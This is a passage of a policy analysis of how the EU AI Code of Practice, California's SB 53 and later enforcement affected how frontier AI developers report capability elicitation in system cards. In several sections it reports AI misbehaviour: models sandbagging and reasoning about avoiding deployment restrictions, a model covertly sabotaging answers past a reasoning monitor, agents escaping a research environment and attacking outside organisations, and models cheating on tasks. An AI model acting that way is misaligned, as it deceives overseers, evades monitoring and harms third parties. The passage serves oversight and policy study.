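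The Code overlaps heavily with the critics' demands. Reed and colleagues faulted Google for omitting human baselines, and Measure 7.3 requires them where they apply. STREAM calls for developers to report which results would have changed their conclusion, and Measure 7.2 calls for the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. STREAM also calls for a sample question, and the Code for five random samples of inputs and outputs. A developer that published any of these after August 2025 could have been responding to the critics or to the Code. But the critics wanted the information made public, and the Code guarantees it only to the AI Office. Publishing more than a high-level summary is therefore weak evidence that a developer was responding to criticism rather than to the Code, or at least that it had a motive other than compliance.

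### Whether companies acted early

GPT-5 came out 20 business days after the final Code, the minimum the drafters considered appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI had hardly any time to redesign its tests or its report around the final text, so if the Code shaped the GPT-5 card, it probably did so through earlier drafts.

Developers certainly knew of those drafts. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part. The drafters held workshops for model developers and received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. One lobbying paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected that some provisions were too complex and inflexible or went beyond the Act.

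The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was in some ways stricter on elicitation than the final version. It defined state-of-the-art elicitation as matching the best-known combination of techniques for the model being evaluated or comparable ones, whether developed by the company or published by outsiders in reproducible form. For the most severe risks, it would have required companies to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research projects.

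The draft also proposed targets for the engineering hours spent on elicitation. Tests for the highest risks would get 75% as many hours as the company spent on elicitation in its largest non-safety project, and tests for lower risks 33%. This would have countered the temptation to try harder when a high score helps sell a product than when it triggers safeguards. But hours are a crude measure of quality, and a company that automated its elicitation could miss the target while testing better than before.

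The drafters dropped all such numerical indicators in March, explaining in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Companies would still run state-of-the-art evaluations and document the results for the AI Office in a Model Report. They would publish information only where necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks, a condition close to the one in the final Code.

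METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for companies based mainly on the Code's third draft, suggests how METR understood the detailed measures. In the template, a company documents its elicitation for every evaluation, including its reasons for choosing the methods and any limitations, and adds a safety margin for under-elicitation. The company also publishes redacted Model Reports with enough information for the public to understand "the quality of elicitation". METR also drew on existing safety frameworks, so that phrase may not reflect the third draft. If it does, then between March and July the drafters removed the only provision for public disclosure about elicitation.

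A comparison that uses spring 2025 as its baseline could understate the Code's effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their reports that spring after the second and third drafts of the Code had come out, so those reports may already reflect some preparation for the rules. Anthropic's February card, which has a separate paragraph on elicitation for each risk area, came out two months after the second draft.

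The evidence that companies complied early is nevertheless thin. Even if they were preparing for the Code in spring 2025, they had not yet published descriptions of elicitation that met STREAM's minimum. They also had little reason to prepare in public, since under the third draft the detailed documentation would go to the AI Office. They may well have complied early by improving their internal records, which outsiders would not have seen.

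OpenAI's existing practice may have led the Code to call for a comparison with and without safeguards, rather than the reverse. OpenAI published its comparison for o1 on 5 December 2024, two weeks before the Code's second draft called for such a comparison for every systemic risk a company identified. The first draft was already public, so OpenAI may have anticipated this, but its own framework had already given it a reason to make the comparison.

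## California's SB 53 and the reports of January to July 2026

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report to the public, whereas signatories of the EU Code must describe their elicitation in detail to a regulator. SB 53 requires far less detail, but it also makes large developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks, and some of those promises concern elicitation.

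### What a developer must publish at release

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every covered developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise:

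- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

A system card that contains this information counts as compliance, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a new kind of document. The law encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, so a developer can comply without following STREAM.

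The word "elicit" appears twice in the law, in two copies of the definition of "critical safety incident". The definition includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but not when the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. The law doesn't mention elicitation as part of testing or reporting, and it requires none of the five items. A large developer could arguably meet its duty on cyber risk by stating, in two sentences, that the model stayed below the threshold and that two outside organisations tested it.

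The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded amendments to SB 53 that simplified the disclosure duties, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic, which the law would bind, endorsed the bill but said the law should eventually require developers to give more detail about their tests.

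The law is much stricter about timing. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when access is given mainly for development or evaluation. In 2025, Google could argue that an experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not trigger its Seoul promises. That argument would be hard to make under SB 53 for a model above the computing threshold.

Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. The description could help readers learn that a prompt or scaffold is missing. But the rule covers only information removed from a document, so it doesn't require a developer to disclose that it never wrote its token limit into the summary.

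### How a promise about elicitation becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it breaks the framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. In a July 2026 guide to frontier AI laws, METR describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding. If a company promises in its framework to fine-tune a model before testing it for dangerous abilities, skipping the fine-tuning could therefore break the law, although SB 53 does not require that step.

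This makes elicitation more clearly enforceable than its disclosure. Disclosure is arguably enforceable too, because the transparency report must summarise the steps a developer took to fulfil its framework. If the framework promises a standard of elicitation, meeting that standard is one of those steps, and a system card that omits it looks incomplete. However, the law sets no minimum level of detail for the summary, so a single sentence might be enough.

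SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer writes that it tested a model with "state-of-the-art elicitation", but its records show one prompt and no tools. That claim would earn no credit on the five items, and it could now lead to a penalty. A cautious lawyer might ask the test team for an accurate description, but deleting the claim would be easier.

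A $1 million penalty alone is unlikely to worry a large developer. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the smallest that the stricter duties could cover. A public lawsuit over safety would probably hurt the developer more by damaging its reputation.

The law also requires more of companies that have made more commitments. xAI and Nvidia made no commitment on elicitation in the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, so they had none to break. A company can remove a commitment if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

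### The elicitation clauses before and after January 2026

METR quotes the clauses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in place shortly before the law took effect.

| Framework | What the company promises | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | To test models without safety training, and to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker | Whether it did at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals |
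| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | To approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract | Whether it used the most capable settings, a version with negligible refusals and the best available scaffolds |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | To "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | Very little, since Google decides what is appropriate |

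Anthropic's clause would be the easiest to enforce because it sets a minimum. OpenAI's clause is more demanding in places, but it describes the company's tests as "intended to approximate" an adversary's results, which would allow a test that falls short of them. OpenAI also says it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. This is a candid acknowledgment of under-elicitation in general, but it doesn't show how far a particular score falls short. None of the three clauses commits its developer to publishing the methods.

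Anthropic changed the legal position of its clause, without having to reword it, by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identified Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

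On Anthropic's account, SB 53 binds the company to its promise of basic fine-tuning only as far as the compliance framework repeats that promise. An opponent could dispute this, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk in a voluntary policy. But keeping two documents gives a company more freedom to be ambitious in one and careful in the other. Anthropic used some of that freedom in February 2026, when it adopted a version of the voluntary policy with less emphasis on fixed thresholds.

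OpenAI was still using its existing Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under the new law, on 5 February 2026. In the system card, it announced that it would clarify one passage of the framework, on safeguards for models used inside the company. The change would require those safeguards in fewer cases. Google had the least reason to rewrite its clause, which was already too loose to cause it much legal trouble.

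This evidence doesn't suggest that the law led to firmer promises about elicitation. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI limited, or would limit, what others could hold each company to. But neither change amounts to a vaguer elicitation clause, and Anthropic might have separated its legal and voluntary policies simply because it expected regulators to have different requirements.

### GPT-5.3-Codex on the five items

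GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model and the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability, a level that calls for extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The marks below are for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on the five items.

| Item | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly met | Two outside testers had a "near-final, representative version"; OpenAI does not identify the snapshot in its own tests |
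| Safeguards active | Partly met | Refusal rates, and how OpenAI allowed for them, but no statement on whether it used a helpful-only version |
| Elicitation techniques | Partly met | Tools and attempts for the cyber tests, much less for biology, and no prompts or token limits for OpenAI's own tests |
| Results under other conditions | Partly met | Enough detail to rescore one biology test, but no paired scores with and without safeguards |
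| Remaining under-elicitation | Partly met | Outside testers' observations on long runs and sandbagging, but no estimate of the effect on OpenAI's scores |

OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 also partly met the items on safeguards and techniques, so those marks did not change, although what OpenAI disclosed did. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that it used helpful-only versions "where relevant" but did not name the tests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it reported that the model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, compared with 30% for the older GPT-5.2-thinking. On OpenAI's other tests, the rate was below 4% for every model.

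OpenAI also disclosed that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A reader can do the same by adding the refusal rate to the published score, which gives an upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had answered everything. This disclosure is more useful than the one for GPT-5.

It also shows how an elicitation clause could lead to a legal dispute. OpenAI's framework describes testing a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and a rate of 8.3% may not be negligible. OpenAI could reply that its scoring rule serves the same purpose. The answer would have changed little in this case, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High risk in biology and applying the corresponding safeguards.

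The cyber tests have the fullest descriptions. In the capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string, using a Linux machine with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported how often the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts "over the best set of rollouts", which could mean two things. The standard formula gives the chance that 12 runs drawn at random from the 16 include a success, so a challenge solved in only one run would count as 75% solved (1 − C(15, 12)/C(16, 12)). If OpenAI instead picked the 12 best runs, the same challenge would count as fully solved.

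For CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real web applications, OpenAI measured the average single-attempt success rate over three runs. It explained that the test was meant to measure consistency, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid detection. It disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. The model scored 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI's most informative results come from its Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks. OpenAI lists a pass or fail for each network, where a pass means at least one success in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, or 80%. Readers can use these results to check the totals. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2-thinking a combined pass rate of 47%, or 7 out of 15, but lists no result for that model on four of the networks. It passed 64% of the 11 with a result. OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario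 called Leaked Token, but in its table that model failed and GPT-5.2-Codex passed.

OpenAI also reviewed the transcripts and found that the model had solved two of the networks by exploiting a logging service that exposed secrets by mistake. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model solved one in the intended way and failed the other.

### What the outside testers found

SB 53 requires a summary of the extent of third-party involvement, and OpenAI's card gives much more detail than that. Irregular, a security lab, gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge, web search and the highest reasoning effort, and made it continue when it gave up or asked for hints. The card describes elicitation better for these tests than for most of OpenAI's own.

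Irregular's scores are still hard to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection. The older GPT-5.2-thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and GPT-5.2-thinking in its own scaffold. Either the older model was better at these tasks or Irregular's scaffold elicited better performance than Codex did. Running GPT-5.3-Codex in both scaffolds would have helped show which explanation is right, and OpenAI's framework calls for the best scaffolds available.

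The strongest evidence of possible under-elicitation came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. It found that the model was still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. OpenAI reported this finding but did not publish the token limits of its own cyber tests, so readers cannot tell whether those tests stopped much earlier.

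Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI did not say whether sandbagging could have lowered the model's scores in OpenAI's own biology tests.

### Where earlier criticism had little effect

Stein-Perlman complained in June 2025 that OpenAI scored its models on only one attempt at each AI research task. Eight months later, OpenAI still scored one of its two tests of AI research ability that way. The test consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the model has to find the cause of each problem. An engineer can often check a suggested cause by running the code, so allowing several attempts would be realistic. OpenAI explained why it counted single attempts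 in CVE-Bench but did not explain why it did so in this test.

The choice matters more for AI research than for cyber or biology because OpenAI ruled out High capability only in AI research.

OpenAI disclosed less about its virology testing of GPT-5.3-Codex than it had for o3. For o3, it had stated the answer format, and Reed and colleagues had shown that this format concealed the model's progress. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio and reported an expert score of 22.1%, but did not specify the answer format.

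These two cases count against the idea that criticism had improved OpenAI's reporting by early 2026, at least on the critics' most precise points. They do not support SB 53 as a cause either, because the law requires neither detail. OpenAI does not mention SB 53 in the card, though it repeatedly refers to its own framework. The section on outside testers fits the law's wording, but OpenAI had described outside testing since GPT-4 in 2023.

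Rising capability explains the detail on cyber tests better than regulation or public criticism does. OpenAI listed the changes it had made to those tests since releasing o3 in April 2025, and presented them as a response to fast-changing cyber capabilities. Its model had also reached a capability threshold for the first time, and the company needed to explain why. One company's system card cannot show how SB 53 affected the industry, but this card contains no detail that only the law would explain.

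Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month, and its card illustrates how test settings vary between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a common test of fixing software faults, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 reason before answering and averaged 25 runs. For Opus 4.5 it had averaged five, apparently with reasoning off. The reasoning alone could have raised the score. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, and OpenAI had long used 477 of the 500 tasks. Scores obtained under such different settings do not support a direct comparison, even when they appear in one table. SB 53 does not address this, since an ordinary coding benchmark need not be part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, and the law sets no common method even for tests that are.

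### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The dispute concerned safeguards, not elicitation. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special protections to prevent any model with High cyber capability from misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High but did not appear to have put those protections in place.

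OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. In the system card, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards for a model used inside the company only if the model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

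Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires only that a company write its own plan, which it may change, and not break it or lie about it.

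OpenAI's defence for omitting the safeguards depends on a negative test result, so it would fail if the tests elicited too little of the model's ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. The card also reports the American government's observation that the model did useful work after tens of hours. This does not prove that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, since analysing software for a long time is different from acting independently in the world.

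SB 53 gave outside critics a legal basis for their complaints. When British parliamentarians accused Google in 2025 of breaking its Seoul commitments, nobody had the authority to decide who was right. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own promise, it could cite a statute, a penalty and an official who could sue. Much of its case rested on facts that OpenAI itself had published, including the High label and the note about the wording.

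Developers could respond to that by writing clearer frameworks and following them, or by publishing fewer details that a critic could compare with the framework. SB 53 limits the second option by requiring a summary of the steps a developer took, but a short summary can easily leave out the elicitation method.

The complaint has had no public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

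### Enforcement by the Attorney General

No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building his office's expertise when the law was new. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (February 2026) describes an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" he was setting up.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. According to Mission Local, the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. This seems to follow from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that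 materially increases catastrophic risk. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Bonta's office nevertheless opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena at the end of September, which it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a case under it can rely on a breach of another statute.

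The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits much the same conduct when the policy is a published framework and the statements concern catastrophic risk. The Midas Project had also accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own policy on models used inside the company, though there is no sign that its complaint led to the lawsuit.

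Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, so they have to use other laws. In November, four organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

The Attorney General's case could affect what developers say about elicitation, even though it is not about disclosure. He alleges, among other things, that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while training and experimenting with models. Testers need to remove some protections to measure a model's full abilities, and OpenAI's framework calls for a version that rarely refuses. The danger comes from running such a version where it can escape. A developer that reports testing a model without safeguards, with hacking tools and internet access,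 gives readers better evidence about elicitation but may now also give a plaintiff evidence of poor containment.

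## Reporting since EU enforcement began in August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and to impose penalties on developers that fell short. The duties, which had applied for a year, did not change. Signatories of the Code of Practice already had to tell the AI Office how they elicited their models.

### The AI Office's new powers

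*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly strong powers. The AI Office can demand documents, including Model Reports. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

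The AI Office's power to evaluate models could matter most for elicitation, because the office could repeat a company's test with more attempts or a better scaffold.

Such work needs specialists, and Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* describes some added help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, whose work includes model testing. The Commission also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which a test engineer could use to report that a company has exaggerated its elicitation.

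According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred initial tool and may use its formal powers if they do not resolve its concerns. A developer could agree in such a dialogue to improve its elicitation without readers of its system cards learning of the agreement.

### The first formal requests

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

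The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). External evaluation is the closest of these to elicitation, but there is no public sign that the AI Office asked companies how they had elicited their models' capabilities.

The first known investigation is about containment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the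 market. If the exemption applies, the AI Office could presumably still demand test results for a model that later went on sale, but it might have little say over how safely the company ran the tests.

A Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine, recall or other order against a frontier developer appears to have become public by early December 2026.

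### What a comparison around this date can show

August 2026 is a better date than August 2025 for isolating the effect of enforcement, because the duties, the final Code and STREAM all arrived within weeks of one another in 2025. The text of the duties did not change in 2026, so new wording could not explain a sudden improvement in reporting.

There are reasons to expect little change in August 2026. Companies had known the date since 2024. The AI Office's new powers also cover models released since August 2025, so a developer that published a system card in July 2026 knew that the Office could soon ask about that model too. And developers still give their detailed accounts of elicitation to the AI Office, not to the public.

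### GPT-6 Astra on the five items

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after enforcement began. The marks below compare OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with its February card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which partly met each of the five items.

| Item | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra | Basis for the Astra mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly met | Partly met | Some detail on outside testers' versions; no snapshot named for OpenAI's own tests |
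| Safeguards active | Partly met | Partly met | Clear for biology, but not for most cyber tests |
| Elicitation techniques | Partly met | Partly met | Tools, attempts and running times for many tests, but no prompts |
| Results under other conditions | Partly met | Met | Paired scores for the ordinary and helpful-only versions; results for one and four attempts on a cyber test |
| Remaining under-elicitation | Partly met | Met | A warning that results are a lower bound, and evidence that OpenAI could miss sandbagging |

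The biology results show why the treatment of refusals matters. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but this score is misleading on its own because it counted refusals as failures. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately limited answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. These figures imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or limited answers, and 6 errors. Excluding the refusals and limited answers would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the warning level.

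OpenAI also published scores for a helpful-only version on three new tests of biological design. That version did slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting which viruses can enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and how a virus will evolve, but worse at predicting protein function (0.35 against 0.40). Neither version crossed a danger threshold. Bowen and colleagues had wanted paired results like these in 2025, and the results suggest that refusals did not lower the ordinary version's scores much on these tests.

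Another result looks more like a fault. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, both versions of Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Each task offered five candidates, one of them correct, so picking one at random each time should score about 20%. Astra may have named several candidates or none, or something may have gone wrong in the test. OpenAI describes other weaknesses of the test but doesn't explain the 0% scores.

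OpenAI's description of its virology test is the best evidence that the company responded to criticism. In February, OpenAI did not report the test's answer format, even though Reed and colleagues had already criticised the format it used for o3. The Astra card explains that the model had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, "as per SecureBio's preferred settings". No rule requires this detail. But SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models before release, so it may have persuaded the company privately.

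OpenAI did less to address Stein-Perlman's complaints about AI research tests. AI research was the only one of the three risk areas in which OpenAI judged Astra to be below its High level, so under-elicitation could do the most harm there. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments (78%). OpenAI wrote that this was below its threshold for High capability but did not specify the threshold or the number of attempts. In another test, where the model has to improve a smaller model, OpenAI set a time limit of five hours instead of the usual ten. It disclosed the change but not how Astra would have done with the full time.

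OpenAI has also stopped using a research test that it ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, because a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Some of that model's failures may therefore have been caused by flaws in the test.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's experts gave the model web access, the standard Codex scaffold and up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to find a way to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to find a way into the official release. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets may have differed, but someone who read only Irregular's results would have underestimated the model.

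OpenAI's most candid disclosure in the card concerns sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This makes every low score in the card less reliable, although it does not show that Astra sandbagged in its real tests. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to publish the result.

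Some of the improvements since February may have begun with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in April and June, before August, so the progress can't simply be credited to enforcement. OpenAI says, for example, that counting refusals as successes is consistent with its previous cards, and it doesn't mention the EU rules in its account of the dangerous-capability tests.

### Anthropic and Google

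The evidence on the other two developers is less direct. Anthropic published system cards nine days before enforcement began and 30 days after. The first, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, describes a model that was no more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic could rely on its assessment of Fable 5. The second, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers a model that Anthropic said advanced the frontier. The greater capability alone could explain a fuller card in September.

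Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so readers need to know which one produced a score to interpret it. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and METR evaluated it in partnership with the company.

Google's model cards are shorter by design. Google DeepMind's list of the cards, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews", and the company put Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous-capability tests in a separate report. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a card dated 13 August, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. Google had last updated that card on 21 July, so part of what it told readers after enforcement began had been written earlier.

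The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October, but a date on Google's list may be that of the latest revision. Google says in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) that it may add updated evaluations to its cards over time. Anyone comparing Google's reports from before and after August therefore needs archived copies. OpenAI makes changes easier to track by putting a dated log of them at the top of the Astra card. The log includes a correction to Astra's scores on a health test.

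### What else happened in those months

OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after a security incident in July 2026 involving its models. This may have led to fuller disclosure, but may also have weakened some elicitation. In one cyber test, partly to make escape harder, OpenAI kept Astra offline and prevented it from installing software, limits that an attacker would not face.

Public criticism also continued. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called OpenAI's April card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. The Astra card could be a response to complaints like this. In the autumn, safety-minded staff resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI, and public attention to AI risk grew. Most of this probably came too late to shape the Astra card, which was published on 3 September, but it could have influenced Google's October card.

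Astra's capabilities explain the fuller disclosure at least as well as any of these causes. OpenAI had never released a model at the Critical level before, and it had to explain both how it knew Astra had reached that level and why the release was safe.

### What outside reviewers added

METR ran two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one in February and March and the other from August to October. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the questions METR wants such assessments to answer: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. These questions go beyond what most system cards cover, but they have little to do with how well a company elicited a model's capabilities in a biology or hacking test.

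METR's evaluations of individual models reveal more about elicitation. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. The guide could help testers avoid the scaffold mismatch that made Irregular's February results harder to interpret.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured in hours of human work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure, but a developer that published only one of these estimates would have concealed how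 much the result depended on the scoring rule.

METR's independence was limited because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Its reviews are also not routine. METR's list of model evaluations has no entries between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and none for GPT-6 Astra or any Gemini model.

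Other testers filled part of the gap for Astra. SecureBio had a helpful-only version and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's safety classifiers off. AISI assessed whether the model could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI reported this limitation but not how many days AISI had, so readers cannot compare that with the 20 business days in the Code.

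### The next American rules

None of the next American rules appears to add a requirement that developers elicit a model's capabilities well or describe how they did so. In METR's comparison of the laws, only the EU Code sets detailed standards for testing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's SB 53 but requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. A company could choose to include a firmer promise about elicitation in its more detailed framework.

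Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits apply only from 2028. Each year, a large developer will have to hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. If a framework promises fine-tuning before dangerous-capability tests, the auditor could ask for proof that the fine-tuning was done, but would have no duty to judge whether it was enough. Audits give companies another reason to keep such promises vague.

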